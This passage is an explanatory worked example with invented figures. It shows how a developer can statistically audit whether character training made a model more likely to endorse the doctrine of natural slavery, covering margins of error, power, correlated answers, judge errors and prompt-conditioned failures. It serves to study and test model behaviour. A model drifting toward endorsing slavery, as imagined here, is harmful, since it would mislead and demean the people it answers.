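Whichever measures a developer chooses, it has to check whether the Assistant's own answers have changed. In an example with invented figures, a developer writes questions like the farm owner's, which test for the doctrine of natural slavery without naming it. It asks the model these questions with no role assigned, before and after character training, and counts the answers that endorse the doctrine. The count rises from 2 of 200 before training to 6 of 200 afterwards.

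The rate has tripled, from 1 to 3 per cent, which sounds alarming. The difference is 2 percentage points, and the usual formula for the margin of error at 95 per cent confidence gives

1.96 × √(0.01 × 0.99 / 200 + 0.03 × 0.97 / 200) ≈ 0.027,

or 2.7 points either way. The true change could plausibly lie anywhere from a fall of 0.7 points to a rise of 4.7. The formula is rough when the counts are this small, but an exact test agrees. If training had changed nothing, 8 endorsements would still divide at least as unevenly as 2 and 6 about 28 per cent of the time.

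So the audit is inconclusive, and the developer shouldn't report that it found no effect. A rise of 4.7 points is as compatible with the data as a small fall. Even the observed rise of 2 points would mean 2,000 more bad answers per 100,000 questions of this kind.

Suppose the developer instead collects 2,000 answers from each version and finds the same rates, with 20 endorsements before and 60 after. Dividing by 2,000 instead of 200 shrinks the margin to about 0.9 points. The change then lies between 1.1 and 2.9 points, so the developer can conclude that the model has shifted. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true change from 1 to 3 per cent, the developer would need roughly 770 answers from each version.

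These sums assume that every answer is an independent piece of evidence, and answers to the same question tend to resemble one another. If the 2,000 answers come from 100 questions asked 20 times each, and the correlation between answers to the same question is 0.3, they are worth only

2,000 / (1 + 19 × 0.3) ≈ 299

independent ones. The margin grows to about 2.2 points and the audit is inconclusive again. Writing more questions helps far more than repeating the old ones, though comparing the two versions question by question would recover some of the lost precision.

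If the judge wrongly flags one answer in a hundred, it would report about 2 endorsements in 200 answers from a model that never endorsed slavery, so people should read every flagged answer. The developer should also repeat the audit with harmless instructions that resemble the training prompts, such as the one about advising estate managers, because an inoculated model could pass with no instruction and fail with that one.
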